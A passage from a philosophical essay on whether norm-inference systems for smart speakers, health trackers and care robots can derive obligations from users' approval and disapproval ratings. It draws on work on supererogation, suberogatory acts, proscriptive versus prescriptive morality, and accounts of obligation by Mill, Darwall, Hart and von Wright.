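Even with that correction, the program wouldn't derive any obligations. It picks the best combination from a list of candidate norms, which the decision maker draws up and Serramia and colleagues assume to be beneficial. The list for the litter game includes two obligations to clean up but no permission to, so the program couldn't have made cleaning up optional by adopting a permission.

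The list matters even more in their example with real data. They use answers from Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic in the 2017 European Values Study to choose norms on adoption by homosexual couples and on divorce when it is justified. The two values are religion, weighted by the share of respondents who call religion important in their lives, and permissiveness, weighted by the share who don't.

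To score the actions, they use answers to whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples and whether divorce can be justified, converted to the scale from −1 to 1. The religious respondents' average is the score for religion, and the others' average is the score for permissiveness. In Sweden, these averages are 0.44 and 0.61 for adoption, so permitting it scores 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56.

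| Country | Weight of religion / permissiveness | Permitting adoption | Permitting divorce | Norms selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.31 / 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.70 | permit both |
| Albania | 0.72 / 0.28 | −0.62 | −0.29 | prohibit both |
| Czech Republic | 0.22 / 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.25 | permit both |

The survey had no questions about *not* adopting or *not* divorcing. Serramia and colleagues assume that not performing an action has the opposite score from performing it, citing the preceptive character of Europe's majority religions. This assumption repeats Meinong's view of omissions. Non-religious Swedes give divorce an average of 0.76, so the assumption implies that they give staying married −0.76 when a divorce would be justified. It is hard to believe that they disapprove of it that much, or at all. Scoring omissions at 0 would have selected the same norms, as Serramia and colleagues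 more or less point out, but only because the candidates were permissions and prohibitions.

If s is always −p, the formula for an obligation, (p − s) / 2, gives p, the approval rating, so the judgment of the omission adds nothing. Since k is 1 in this illustration, an obligation on homosexual couples in Sweden to adopt would have scored 0.56, the same as the permission. With a lower k, the obligation would have scored higher. Serramia and colleagues left obligations off the list because they "do not seem prima-facie reasonable candidate norms". They are obviously right, but they knew this without the scores, and the scores would have given no grounds for the program to exclude obligations.

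### Duties that earn no praise

The formulas may be at fault rather than the idea behind them. According to the original principle, an action is suitable to be made obligatory if it is good to do and bad to omit. A programmer could turn this into a simple rule that makes all such actions, and only those, obligatory.

The requirement that the action be good to do looks unnecessary. Someone who repays 20 dollars on the agreed day deserves no praise, though they would deserve blame for keeping the money. Repaying a debt is then neutral to do and bad to omit, like returning a greeting, so the rule doesn't make it obligatory. McNamara gives a more extreme example. He is obliged not to kill his neighbours' children, but he wonders whether he deserves praise for leaving them alive when he has no wish to kill them, or when only fear stops him. Juruś raises the same doubt about Chisholm, who held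 that refraining from something forbidden is always obligatory. If obligatory acts are good, then refraining from killing someone must be good, but it looks neutral at best.

A defender of the rule can reply that we praise people, while the rule is about actions. Repaying a debt is good because the lender gets his money back, but we don't praise the borrower, since repaying is easy and everyone expects it. McNamara himself insists on separating judgements of agents from judgements of acts.

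This works for debts but less well for the neighbours' children. Leaving them alive benefits them only in comparison with killing them. The defender could say that "good" means "better than the omission". Leaving them alive would then be good, but so would any neutral action that is bad to omit, and the requirement was supposed to exclude those actions.

It is simpler to drop the requirement. An action would then be obligatory if it is bad to omit and not bad to do. Without the second condition, a borrower who made two incompatible promises would be obliged both to return the car and not to return it. The rule handles debts and murder correctly, and we don't have to decide whether they involve praise.

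The formula of Serramia and colleagues also gives an obligation to repay debts a positive score, but it can give an obligation to perform a heroic act the same score. If repaying scores 0 and not repaying scores −1, the obligation to repay gets 0.5. If throwing oneself on a grenade scores 1 and not doing so scores 0, the obligation to do it also gets 0.5. Because the formula averages the two judgements, strong praise for acting can make up for a complete lack of blame for not acting.

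### Bad omissions that breach no duty

The revised rule relies entirely on the omission being bad, which doesn't seem to be enough to make the action obligatory. Suppose a guest forgets to thank his host for dinner. The host is a little hurt, and the other guests think less of the guest who forgot. It was bad not to say thank you, but he hasn't broken an obligation in the way he would have if he had borrowed money from the host and kept it.

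Mellema calls an action "quasi-supererogatory" if it is praiseworthy to do and blameworthy to omit but still not obligatory. In his example, a husband in a restaurant hears a man at the next table loudly mocking his wife's disabilities. He badly wants to empty the man's plate over him, but he controls himself. His restraint deserves some praise, and giving in would have deserved some blame, because it would have upset his wife and the restaurant's owner and ruined an expensive suit. Yet Mellema thinks the husband had no obligation to resist.

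The example is not very convincing, because it assumes that tipping food over someone is bad but not forbidden, and many people will think it is forbidden. Mellema invites readers who disagree to substitute their own example. The forgotten thanks is a better one because it does no damage and few people would want a rule against it. "Owed favours", which McNamara discusses, are also better examples. Suppose a man has helped his friend move house three times. It would be shabby of her to refuse to help him now, but if she had to help, it wouldn't be a favour.

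A defender of the rule may answer that some duties are small. On this view, the guest had a duty to thank his host, and forgetting to do so was a minor violation. More generally, the defender may add, whatever deserves blame is prohibited. McNamara thinks this principle has more supporters than the corresponding one about praise, which would make every praiseworthy act obligatory. The principle about blame implies that no acts are bad but not prohibited, and many philosophers doubt that such acts exist.

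McNamara gives a counterexample. A single parent has just lost his savings in a stock market crash but doesn't know it yet. As far as he can tell, he could easily spare 20 dollars for a good friend who has helped him before, but he callously refuses. He deserves blame for refusing, yet he was obliged to keep the money because his children will need every cent. If this is right, a person can deserve blame for an omission that was his duty.

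The defender can avoid this case by judging the act instead of the person. Given the crash, it was a good thing that the money stayed in the family, however callous the father was. McNamara agrees that the link with obligation is more plausible for good and bad acts than for praise and blame. But this doesn't help with the case of the forgotten thanks, since failing to thank a host is a bad thing to do even without a bad motive.

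Another reply is that an omission has to be bad *enough*, the idea behind the limit in Sven Ove Hansson's principle of contranegativity. But some violations of obligations are trivial. Someone who promises to return a pen on Monday and returns it on Tuesday has broken an obligation, but hardly anyone will care. Forgetting to thank a host who spent two days cooking is worse. McNamara makes the same point about offences, some of which may reflect much more poorly on a person than neglecting a trivial obligation. A limit strict enough to include the pen would also make thanking the host obligatory.

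Finally, the defender could tell people to call an omission bad only when it violates an obligation. That would give the right answer for both the pen and the host, but people would then be reporting what they consider obligatory, leaving the program no obligations to derive.

In McNamara's framework, knowing how people judge both doing and omitting an act is not enough to show that the act is obligatory. Combining the seven possible pairs of judgements with three statuses (obligatory, optional and prohibited) gives 21 positions. Two plausible principles reduce these to 15: praiseworthy acts are always permitted, and blameworthy acts are never obligatory. Even then, an optional act can have any of the seven pairs, and an obligatory act can have any of the four in which doing it is good or neutral and omitting it is bad or neutral.

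A rule for inferring obligation from the two judgements requires much stronger principles than these. If all and only praiseworthy acts are obligatory, and all and only blameworthy acts are prohibited, then every act is a duty, a wrong or indifferent, which is the traditional division that Urmson attacked. The father in the stock market example is a reason to doubt even the second of the two weaker, plausible principles, because his refusal was both blameworthy and obligatory.

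Knowing how people judge an omission can rule out an obligation. If Ruth says a missing summary is fine with her, her preferences are no reason for her tracker to treat sending one as a duty, however much she likes the summaries. (A law or a contract might still require it.) If Maria says a missing summary is bad, an obligation is a serious possibility, but her answer alone doesn't show whether the omission is more like an unpaid debt or a forgotten thank-you.

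### Wine or dessert

Judging one omission at a time misses obligations that leave people a choice. For example, if a guest has to bring either wine or dessert to a dinner, it is fine for him to leave out either one, since he may be bringing the other. Someone who asked only about each omission separately would conclude that he need not bring anything.

McNamara uses a case of this kind to criticise the usual definition of supererogation. A soldier on guard is permitted to defend the camp from either of two positions. The forward position is better for the camp, and the rear position is slightly safer for her. During a massive attack, she holds the rear position, facing almost certain death. Her act is praiseworthy, but it is also optional and not bad to omit, since she could have held the forward position instead. By the usual definition, her act is therefore supererogatory. But she has done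 the least she was permitted to do, so she hasn't gone beyond her duty. McNamara concludes that a supererogatory act must also be one that someone doing only the minimum would not perform.

The same thing can happen over a lifetime. Mellema mentions people who persistently pass up chances to do something supererogatory. Refusing every time may be at least mildly blameworthy, even if no single refusal is bad. John Stuart Mill thought we have an "imperfect duty" to be charitable at some time or other, although no particular occasion requires it.

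People also have to judge leaving several actions undone together, as when the kitchen speaker plays neither jazz nor Bach. With two kinds of music, there are only three omissions to ask the speaker's owner about. With fifty albums, there are fifty single omissions and about a thousand trillion combinations. Nearly all of these combinations are irrelevant, but a designer has to know to ask about silence, when none of the albums is played.

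## Why should disapproval establish a prohibition if approval cannot establish an obligation?

A man who objects to his kitchen speaker staying silent is objecting to an omission. The smart speaker systems never collect such objections, although they act on objections to things a device does. In all of this work, strong disapproval of sharing data leads to a prohibition, but since 2023 strong approval has led only to a permission. The footnote explaining why there are no obligations doesn't explain why prohibitions are easier to justify.

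### Applying the rule to omissions

Prohibiting an action is the same as obliging its omission. In *Defending the Suberogatory*, Atkins and Nance (2015) call it a familiar fact that one can define obligatory and impermissible acts in terms of each other. A system that turns disapproval into prohibitions therefore already derives obligations, though only obligations *not* to do something. A few steps lead from there to ordinary obligations:

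1. If a user disapproves of x strongly enough, x is prohibited.
2. "x is prohibited" means O(not-x).
3. Now let x be the omission of an action a. If the user disapproves of not-a strongly enough, the result is O(not-not-a).
4. Not omitting a is the same as doing a, so the result is O(a).

Suppose Maria rates a missing health summary at −0.9. If the rule works for omissions as it does for acts, her tracker has to send the summary.

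A user can pass four judgements on sending the summary:

| The user's judgement | Resulting norm | Do the smart speaker systems ask? |
|---|---|---|
| approves of sending | permission to send | yes |
| disapproves of sending | prohibition on sending | yes |
| approves of not sending | permission not to send | no |
| disapproves of not sending | obligation to send | no |

Approval, unlike disapproval, supports only a permission, whether it is approval of an act or of an omission. A user who is happy for her assistant to keep her playlists private hasn't prohibited it from sharing them. So it is consistent to derive prohibitions from disapproval without deriving obligations from approval. The last row still belongs, because it also relies on disapproval.

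In the 2024 consensus model of Serramia and colleagues, every basic context has a negation, but actions don't. The contexts include both "notified" and "not notified", but there is no action "not share". Claire can therefore object if the assistant shares a file without notifying her, but not if it fails to share one.

A programmer could add "withhold" as a second action. If Anna, Ben and Claire all disapproved of withholding the minutes of their meeting, the program's search for prohibitions would find one on withholding them. This would amount to an obligation to share them. The programmer would also need to specify that the assistant always does one or the other, since the program might otherwise prohibit both. With a similar prohibition on staying silent, the care robot in the nursing home could no longer comply by never playing music.

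These systems lack obligations partly because nobody asks about omissions. The footnote is right that approval of an action isn't enough to make it obligatory, but disapproval of omitting it would support an obligation with the same kind of evidence that supports the prohibitions.

It is bad if a guest forgets to thank his host, but he doesn't seem to have violated an obligation. If disapproving of this omission doesn't make thanking obligatory, then disapproval doesn't always establish a prohibition, at least for omissions. The same may be true of acts.

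### Bad but not forbidden

The philosopher Julia Driver argued in 1992 that some acts are bad to do but not forbidden, and called them suberogatory. Chisholm's "offences" are an earlier version of the idea. In one of Driver's cases, which Atkins and Nance retell, a passenger boarding a train would like the window seat, but if he takes it, a happy couple can't sit together. He has a right to the seat, and giving it up would be generous, yet taking it seems worse than neutral.

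The train case is a bigger problem for a rule about disapproval than Chisholm's rude diner. Emptying a plate over the diner is bad to do and neutral to omit, so a cautious programmer could avoid prohibiting it by requiring that the omission also be good. Serramia and colleagues start from such a requirement in their work on norms for whole societies. But on the train, taking the seat is bad and leaving it to the couple is good, so even the stricter rule would prohibit taking it, which is a mistake if Driver is right.

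In *Denying the Suberogatory*, Liberto (2012) objects that we can explain Driver's cases without a special category. As Atkins and Nance present her argument, Driver wrongly assumes that every impermissible act violates somebody's rights. According to Liberto, letting a toddler drown to save an expensive suit is impermissible but violates no right. She calls such acts "mere wrongs". Other people have a moral reason to prevent rights violations, but not necessarily mere wrongs, and they even have a reason not to interfere with mere wrongs.

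Liberto thinks that the action in each of Driver's cases is either neutral or wrong once we fill in the details. For example, taking the seat is wrong if the couple announce that these are their last hours together before one of them leaves for war.

Atkins and Nance reply that "impermissible" ordinarily means "forbidden", and that it is hard to see how an act can be forbidden if nobody has any reason to prevent it. They also apply Liberto's move to good acts. If we invented "mere duties", which are obligatory although nobody need have a reason to compel anyone to perform them, we could say that the soldier who throws himself on the grenade fulfils a mere duty. Supererogatory acts would then disappear as well, which few ethicists would accept.

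Driver argues that supererogatory acts are not always better than obligatory ones. A soldier who refuses under torture to reveal where his comrades are only does his duty, but his refusal deserves more praise than many acts that people usually count as supererogatory. The example counters a possible difference between supererogatory and suberogatory acts, namely that supererogatory acts are better than obligatory ones while suberogatory acts are not worse than forbidden ones.

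The comparison with mere duties shows that Liberto's definition proves too much, but it doesn't show that suberogatory acts exist. Someone can drop the definition and still think that taking the seat is a small wrong. The drowning toddler is also an awkward example for Liberto, since a bystander surely has a reason to make the man in the suit help. Still, her advice to examine each case in detail is sensible, and Atkins and Nance agree with it.

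People can coherently disapprove of an act without wanting to forbid it, so anyone who collects ratings can't infer a prohibition from a negative rating alone. A man might rate "play the same album twice in a row" at −0.5 because it bores him. If his speaker does it anyway, he may change the music without thinking that the speaker has broken a rule.

### Wrong, but nobody may interfere

In the lecture *Blame and the Suberogatory*, Driver describes some suberogatory acts as cases where people stand on their rights although the balance of moral reasons suggests they shouldn't. According to class notes from Pomona College, Jeremy Waldron's 1981 article "A Right to Do Wrong" makes the different claim that a person can have a right that others not interfere with what he does, even if some of it is wrong. The notes also attribute to him the stronger claim that, given the nature of rights, there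 *must* be such a right.

A person can have a right to do wrong because "right" has more than one meaning. *Rights to Do Wrong*, a set of class notes from Pomona College, distinguishes liberties from claim-rights. A person has a liberty to do something if he has no duty not to do it, which makes it permitted. He has a claim-right against interference if other people have a duty not to stop him. Suppose a woman votes against a candidate only because he is an immigrant. If that is wrong, she has no moral liberty to do it, but other people still have a duty not to stop her.

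An old objection is that calling an act a right concedes that it isn't wrong. In 1858 Abraham Lincoln argued against Stephen Douglas, who wanted to let each community decide whether to have slavery, that if slavery is wrong, nobody can have a right to it. Lincoln was right about slavery, but that is because slavery violates the rights of the people enslaved. It doesn't follow that others may interfere with every wrong act. A more careful critic could say that the convincing examples of a right to do wrong involve acts whose wrongness is open to dispute, and that people lose their protection from interference once an act is unquestionably impermissible. But the voter's motive seems clearly wrong, and her vote still seems protected.

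Waldron's claim shows that a prohibition on someone's act doesn't automatically entitle others to enforce it. The voter's act is still morally prohibited, so the claim doesn't show that disapproval fails to establish a prohibition. The distinction matters when a device could control what other people do. If every other resident disapproves of a man's insulting remarks, the care robot might have a good reason not to repeat them, but it would need a further reason to drown him out with music.

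### Refusal as a veto

Privacy better justifies treating disapproval as a prohibition. Some things are off limits to others unless the person concerned agrees. A surgeon may not normally operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the operation would do her good. If she consents, he may operate, but her consent doesn't oblige him to. He might think the risks are too high or a colleague would do it better.

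Sharing a user's data, such as her playlists, is also prohibited by default. Her approval lifts the prohibition, and her disapproval leaves it in place. This explains why approval leads to a permission and disapproval to a prohibition, without assuming that every bad act is forbidden. She may refuse for a silly reason or for none, and she need not think that sharing the data is bad.

The defence doesn't quite fit the systems it is meant to defend, though, because a veto doesn't depend on how strongly someone objects. If a threshold of −0.25 separates prohibitions from cases without a norm, a user at −0.2 hasn't prohibited the action, even though she hasn't consented to it.

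Another problem is that when ratings are predicted, the appeal to consent supports prohibitions better than permissions. If people with views similar to a user's refuse to share their contacts, a device has good reason to be careful with hers, but their agreeing to share wouldn't mean that she has agreed.

Disapproval isn't a veto in the consensus model either, since Anna's objection to sharing voice recordings doesn't make sharing them prohibited. Giving Anna a veto over recordings of her voice would require a different rule, one that permits sharing only if everyone recorded agrees and prohibits it if any of them objects.

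Vetoes also apply only to some actions. Ben may dislike Anna sending her own holiday photos to a colleague, but they aren't his photos. A resident who dislikes jazz has no more control over the common room than one who loves it. In such cases, disapproval is one consideration among others.

It is harder to say whether the appeal to consent justifies having no obligations. A patient's control over her body means a surgeon must not operate if she refuses. It doesn't give her control over his working hours, so her disapproval of his *not* operating has less force. Who is entitled to demand an action is a separate question. But Maria's tracker belongs to her, and sending a summary takes up nobody's time, so the surgeon's reasons for declining don't apply to the tracker if she objects to a missing summary.

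### Rules one can obey by doing nothing

Another defence is that prohibitions are easy to obey. A speaker that must not play any of fifty albums can obey all fifty prohibitions by staying silent, whereas fifty obligations to play them would conflict. Obligations also take time, energy and money, as when the agents in the litter game have to carry rubbish to a bin and arrive late.

People face the same limits. In *Proscriptive versus Prescriptive Morality*, Janoff-Bulman, Sheikh and Hepp (2009) point out that all cultures limit duties to help, because nobody can help everyone in every way. They also describe research by Grazyna Kochanska and colleagues on children aged 14 to 45 months. At every age tested, children followed "don'ts", such as not playing with an attractive forbidden toy, better than "dos", such as tidying up toys. Children who followed one kind of rule well didn't reliably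 follow the other kind well.

These are good reasons to impose few obligations and to check that they don't conflict, but not to impose none. Sending one summary each evening conflicts with very little, and a designer can specify what the tracker should do when its battery is low.

Some prohibitions require activity. If the care robot is lifting a resident out of bed, it must not drop him, and it can't obey that rule by switching itself off. Once the rules prohibit omissions, doing nothing is no longer safe. So among rules derived from disapproval, only prohibitions on starting something new have the advantage.

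The defence is stronger when it rests on whether mistakes can be undone. If a device wrongly infers that it must not share a file, the user can usually tell it to go ahead, but if it wrongly infers that it must share the file, she can't make the recipient forget the contents. It therefore makes sense, in matters of privacy, to require better evidence for an obligation than for a prohibition. Where an omission is harder to undo than an act, the same reasoning supports requiring better evidence for the prohibition.

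### How strictly people take "do not"

Perhaps the systems are following their users, who may mean "don't" more strictly than "do". Janoff-Bulman and colleagues tested this idea in seven studies with undergraduates. They call rules about what we should not do *proscriptive* and rules about what we should do *prescriptive*.

In one study, 89 students completed sentences beginning with "I should" or "I should not". The most common "should not" answers were lying, hurting others, cheating and stealing. The most common "should" answers were being honest, helping others, being kind and respecting others. On a scale of abstractness from 1 to 4, the "should" answers averaged 2.56 and the "should not" answers 1.65. That may be a practical reason why prohibitions are easier to write down, since it is clearer what counts as stealing than what counts as being kind.

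For the next study, the researchers drew up 14 things to do and 14 things to avoid, mostly based on earlier answers. They asked 72 students how strongly people should or should not do each one, and how far the decision was a matter of personal preference, like choosing a flavour of ice cream. The two lists scored about the same on the first question (7.38 for the dos and 7.45 for the don'ts, out of 9), but the students considered the dos more a matter of preference (6.52 versus 6.09).

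General labels such as "be generous" might have caused this difference, so Janoff-Bulman and colleagues wrote 20 specific scenarios. In one of the ten "do" scenarios, Mary passes a homeless man who asks for change and considers giving him two dollars, the price of a night in a shelter. In one of the ten "don't" scenarios, Sarah is already in debt and thinks about buying a very expensive television. Different groups of students then answered different questions about the scenarios:

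| Question, with answers from 1 to 9 | Students | "Don't" scenarios | "Do" scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strongly should the person avoid it, or do it? | 173 | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| How far is it a matter of personal preference? | 173 | 6.17 | 6.85 |
| How much do you approve when the person does the bad thing, or fails to do the good thing? | 179 | 3.55 | 4.36 |
| How moral is the person who avoids the bad thing, or does the good thing? | 178 | 5.36 | 6.76 |

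The difference in the first row is not statistically significant, but the other three differences are. So the students found the "don'ts" somewhat more binding and disapproved more when somebody ignored one, but they gave more credit for following a "do".

The third row includes judgements of omissions, which the smart speaker survey left out. Converted to the scale from −1 to 1, the average rating is about −0.36 for the bad acts and −0.16 for the omissions. With a threshold of −0.25, a system would prohibit the average bad act and adopt no norm about the average omission. This is weak support for deriving only prohibitions, because the ratings are averages over ten scenarios and a user like Maria disapproves of a particular omission much more strongly.

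The second row is evidence against the idea that disapproval establishes a prohibition. Even the "don'ts" scored above the midpoint of 5 for personal preference. On average, the students thought that people like Sarah shouldn't do these things, but also that the decision was largely up to them. A system that prohibited Sarah's purchase because others disapprove would take account of only the first of these judgments.

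The studies also don't isolate the difference between "do" and "don't". Giving money to a homeless man and buying a television on credit differ in many ways besides the form of the rule. Janoff-Bulman and colleagues matched the two sets for how strongly the students thought people should follow them, but other differences remain, such as whether the act mainly affects the person who does it. They accept that "tell the truth" and "do not lie" may be essentially equivalent, which counts against treating every "don't" as stricter than every "do".

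There doesn't seem to be a direct replication of the seven studies, though one may exist. It is also unclear whether people behave as if "don'ts" were stricter. *Is Thou Shalt Not > Thou Shalt?*, a meta-analysis on the programme of a conference in August 2026, starts from the premise that existing research hasn't clearly established this. It compares compliance with "dos" and "don'ts" in published experiments that observed behaviour rather than relying on self-reports.

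At most, such findings help a designer interpret what users say. A user who disapproves of an act may be more likely to want a strict rule than one who disapproves equally strongly of an omission. But the findings come from students judging moral scenarios, so a designer would have to check whether they also hold for people instructing their own devices.

### When doing nothing does the harm

Suppose a resident of the nursing home falls at night and can't get up, and only the care robot is nearby. He once rated "call a nurse if I fall" at 0.9 and "leave me on the floor" at −1. The first rating supports permitting the robot to call a nurse. If disapproval is enough for a prohibition, the second rating prohibits the robot from leaving him there, and since it can call a nurse, it must do so.

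The appeal to consent is not a reason to ignore the second rating. The resident has agreed to the call, so his control over his own data is not a reason against it. If he had clearly refused to let the robot tell the staff about his health, his refusal would conflict with his safety.

The burden of acting matters little here either. A call for help takes a few seconds, while a robot that does nothing obeys every prohibition on acts but leaves the resident on the floor. If two residents fall and only one nurse is on duty, there has to be a rule for deciding whom she helps first. It would be absurd to call nobody because she can't help both at once.

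People may generally be more lenient about omissions than about acts, but how lenient they are depends on the relationship between the people involved. Janoff-Bulman and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron in which people usually blamed harmful acts more than harmful omissions. The difference was largest when the people involved were strangers and smaller when they were friends. Janoff-Bulman and colleagues also note that parents and teachers have stricter duties to help than strangers do. A robot that looks after nursing home residents is more like a carer than a passer-by, so people would probably not be lenient if it failed to call.

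The resident could also give −1 to an evening without music in the common room. The robot's designers would then need to know whether he is complaining about the silence or has a claim to music that the robot must meet.

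## What turns a judgement about an action into a demand?

Walter, the resident who gives −1 to an evening without music, dislikes the silence almost as much as he could. The music comes from Nora, a carer who sometimes plays the piano in the common room after her shift. Walter loves it when she plays and is miserable when she goes home instead. Does she have to play this Friday?

Whatever Walter feels, Nora may go home if she just plays whenever she is in the mood. If she has promised him that she will play, she is obliged to, like the driver who promised a friend a lift to the airport. The promise gives Walter a right to hold her to it, which his ratings didn't. Several philosophers think obligation always involves something of this sort. On their view, someone must be answerable for the act, and judging how good or bad the act is doesn't make anyone answerable.

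### Like a debt

John Stuart Mill gives an early version of this view in *On the Connexion Between Justice and Utility*, the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism*. He writes that a duty "may be exacted from a person, as one exacts a debt". On his account, we call an act wrong only if we think the person deserves some punishment for it, whether from the law, other people's opinion or his own conscience. We may have good reasons not to insist on a duty, but the person who owes it couldn't fairly complain if we did.

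Mill contrasts duties with things that we would like people to do, admire them for doing and "perhaps dislike or despise them for not doing", but don't think they are bound to do. This category already covers the guest who forgets to thank his host. Mill's test is whether we would want to see the person compelled to act or "only persuaded and exhorted". Walter may ask Nora to play, or tell her how lovely it was last time, but he may insist only if she has promised.

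Mill counts a guilty conscience as punishment, so the word can apply even to what follows a missed piano evening, though it sounds strong. The more important condition is that the person deserves the punishment. If Walter sulks for a week every time Nora goes home, she suffers for it, but his sulking doesn't give her a duty to stay.

Laws sometimes mention only the penalty. Kaufmann (2026), in *Priority modality*, discusses a Massachusetts provision under which anyone who sells a cigarette to a person under 18 "shall be punished by a fine" of at least 100 dollars. It appears to prohibit the sale only indirectly, as Kaufmann notes. If it had said that the seller "shall pay a fee", a shopkeeper could have taken it for the price of a licence. (The version that Kaufmann looked up in 2025 puts an explicit ban first.)

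Mill also thinks that some duties give a particular person a right. Nora's promise gives Walter a right to this Friday's music. An imperfect duty, such as the duty to be charitable, gives nobody such a right.

### When blame would be warranted

Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), replaces Mill's appeal to punishment with an appeal to feelings. Roughly, an act is wrong if it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry with him. Stephen Darwall, in the same tradition, holds in *Bipolar Obligation* (2013) that an act is wrong if and only if doing it without excuse would be blameworthy.

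The clause about excuses distinguishes two ways of escaping blame, excuse and justification. Suppose Nora forgets her promise because she has been up for two nights with a sick child. She has let Walter down, but she has an excuse, so he shouldn't blame her. If she instead misses the evening because another resident has collapsed and needs her, she has a justification and hasn't done anything wrong.

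Darwall uses "blame" to mean more than finding fault. He follows P. F. Strawson, who grouped blame with resentment and guilt as attitudes through which we implicitly demand something of a person. Annoyance and disgust involve no such demand, so Walter could be annoyed by the silence in the way he is annoyed by rain.

Blame also involves a view about the person's reasons. As Darwall (2017) explains in *What Are Moral Reasons?*, we can't coherently blame someone for an act while accepting that she had sufficient reason to do it. If Walter blamed Nora for going home, he would have to think that her reasons for going weren't good enough. Admiration has no such implication. However much he admires her for giving up a free evening to play, he can still think that going home would have been just as reasonable.

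According to Darwall, adding more reasons for an action doesn't turn a recommendation into a demand. Two people can agree that morality most strongly recommends a certain act and still disagree about whether it is obligatory. One may think we must always do what is best, while the other, like the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, makes an exception for acts that require too much personal sacrifice. If "obligatory" meant "most strongly recommended", they would have nothing to disagree about. Darwall traces the distinction to Francisco Suárez, who separated "law" from "counsel" in the early seventeenth century.

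The argument shows that Scheffler's position is coherent, not that it is right. A maximiser may think it badly mistaken, but its coherence is enough to establish that recommending an act is different from requiring it.

### Who may insist?

Darwall adds the idea of standing, the authority to make a demand of someone. If Nora has promised Walter that she will play, he can insist that she do so, release her from the promise, expect an apology if she doesn't come, and forgive her. Ilse, another resident, overheard the promise and would enjoy the music just as much, but she can't release Nora or forgive her on Walter's behalf.

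Ilse has a kind of authority too. Darwall distinguishes Walter's "individual" authority from the "representative" authority that everyone, including Nora herself, has as a member of the moral community. Ilse may therefore blame Nora for breaking her word. But according to Darwall's *Why Obligations Can't Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down*, someone may be entitled to blame a wrongdoer inwardly without being entitled to do so in public.

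R. Jay Wallace has suggested that it is appropriate to speak of demands only where one person owes something to another. Darwall disagrees, because he thinks people could have duties that they owe to nobody, such as a duty not to wantonly destroy beauty. Schaab (2022), in *Moral Obligation*, argues that small differences between the two accounts lead to very different conclusions about the place of obligation in practical reasoning and moral psychology. The accounts agree about Nora's promise to Walter, since she clearly owes the music to him.

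### Is the account circular?

The natural explanation of why it would be right to blame Nora for going home is that she had to play. But then we can't also explain why she had to play by saying that it would be right to blame her.

Standing runs into a similar problem. When a sergeant orders her troops to fall in, she gives them a reason they didn't have before. As Wallace objects, blaming someone doesn't create a moral demand in this way. Nora would be wrong to break her promise even if nobody ever mentioned it. *Rights and the second-person standpoint* finds a kind of paradox in Darwall's holding both that addressing a demand to someone gives her a reason she wouldn't otherwise have had and that all moral obligation works this way. It is unclear how a demand could create Nora's reason if she was already obliged before anyone made it, since the demand would then only remind her of her obligation.

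Gibbard's reply to the problem about blame is that we can identify guilt and anger, like other emotions, by their typical causes and effects, without first having the idea of wrongness. This makes the definition of wrongness less obviously circular, but it does not settle when anger is warranted.

Darwall says that the concepts of wrongness and blameworthiness are tied together, but that he isn't trying to reduce the first to the second. He accepts that notions such as claim, authority and accountability form a circle in which each implies the others. A review of *The Second-Person Standpoint*, his main book on the subject, describes demands that nobody has uttered as standing demands of the moral community, which don't depend on anyone making them at a particular moment.

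The best reply is that Nora's promise explains both why she has to play and why Walter could rightly blame her if she didn't. Neither has to explain the other. Similarly, taking out a loan makes someone owe the money and entitles the bank to ask for it.

On this reply, warranted blame distinguishes obligations from things we merely admire, but it doesn't explain what creates an obligation. To find that out, we have to look for promises, orders, roles and rules. Even a complete record of whom the residents blame, and for what, would contain only their opinions about who was obliged to do what, and some of those opinions could be wrong.

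### The parts of an order

An order is the clearest case in which someone creates an obligation. In the Gifford Lectures, von Wright lists six parts of a prescription, by which he means a norm that one agent gives to another. Three of them are the character, content and condition mentioned earlier. The other three are the authority who issues the prescription, the subject who receives it and the occasion for which it holds. Suppose the manager of the home tells Nora to play on Friday:

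| Part | The manager's order to Nora | Walter's rating of 1 for piano music |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | the manager | none |
| Subject | Nora | none |
| Character | must | none |
| Content | playing the piano for half an hour | playing the piano |
| Condition | if the common room is free | in the evening |
| Occasion | this Friday at eight | none |

Walter and the manager have the same act in mind, and both mention circumstances. But Walter's rating doesn't come from anyone acting as an authority, and it isn't addressed to Nora or anyone else. Even if he approved more strongly, the empty cells would stay empty.

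Von Wright thinks every prescription also involves a sanction and promulgation, which means making the prescription known to its subject. If the manager decides that Nora is to play but forgets to tell her, he hasn't yet given her an order.

He doesn't count advice, requests or recommendations as prescriptions. Walter could fill several of the empty cells by asking Nora to play this Friday at eight. His request would have a speaker, an addressee and a date, but it wouldn't have the character "must".

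The list doesn't fit every obligation. Von Wright says that anyone who doesn't think God gave the moral law can't use moral principles as examples of prescriptions addressed to everybody. Nora's promise doesn't fit well either, because she would be both authority and subject, and von Wright thinks people can give themselves orders only in a secondary sense.

### Rules that nobody issued

Suppose no manager is involved. The carers who can play have always taken turns on Fridays, and tonight is Nora's turn.

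In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained how such a rule differs from a habit. If most carers have tea at four, nobody minds when one doesn't. If there is a rule that they take turns at the piano, the others criticise a carer who skips her turn and think the criticism is justified, and she normally agrees. Hart thought that people speak of an obligation when the pressure to conform is serious and insistent. But pressure alone isn't enough, since we say that a man who hands his money to a gunman was obliged to do it, but not that he had an obligation to.

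In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms by people's expectations. Nora follows the norm about turns because she believes that enough of the other carers take theirs and that enough of them think she should take hers. If she stopped believing either, she would rather go home. The second belief is about what the others require of her, and she could have it without knowing whether they like the piano.

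Such a rule can exist even when nobody approves of the activity. Each carer may privately find the Friday evenings tedious but keep playing because she thinks the others insist on it. A survey asking whether the carers approve of the music would show no support for it, although they all feel bound to play.

Hart and Bicchieri describe when a group *treats* people as bound, which does not establish that those people have a duty. Darwall points out that custom and etiquette can exist without giving anyone a genuine reason to follow them. If the carers also expect each other to work unpaid every Sunday, Nora faces real pressure to do so but may well have no duty to.

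### "Ought" and "must"

English uses "ought" to recommend and "must" or "have to" to require, although people use these words loosely. In an example from Kai von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou, which Vander Klok and Hohaus repeat, employees must wash their hands, while non-employees really ought to wash theirs too. In Kaufmann's test, one can say that Mary ought to get her cat vaccinated but doesn't have to. It sounds wrong to say that she has to but that it isn't the case that she ought to.

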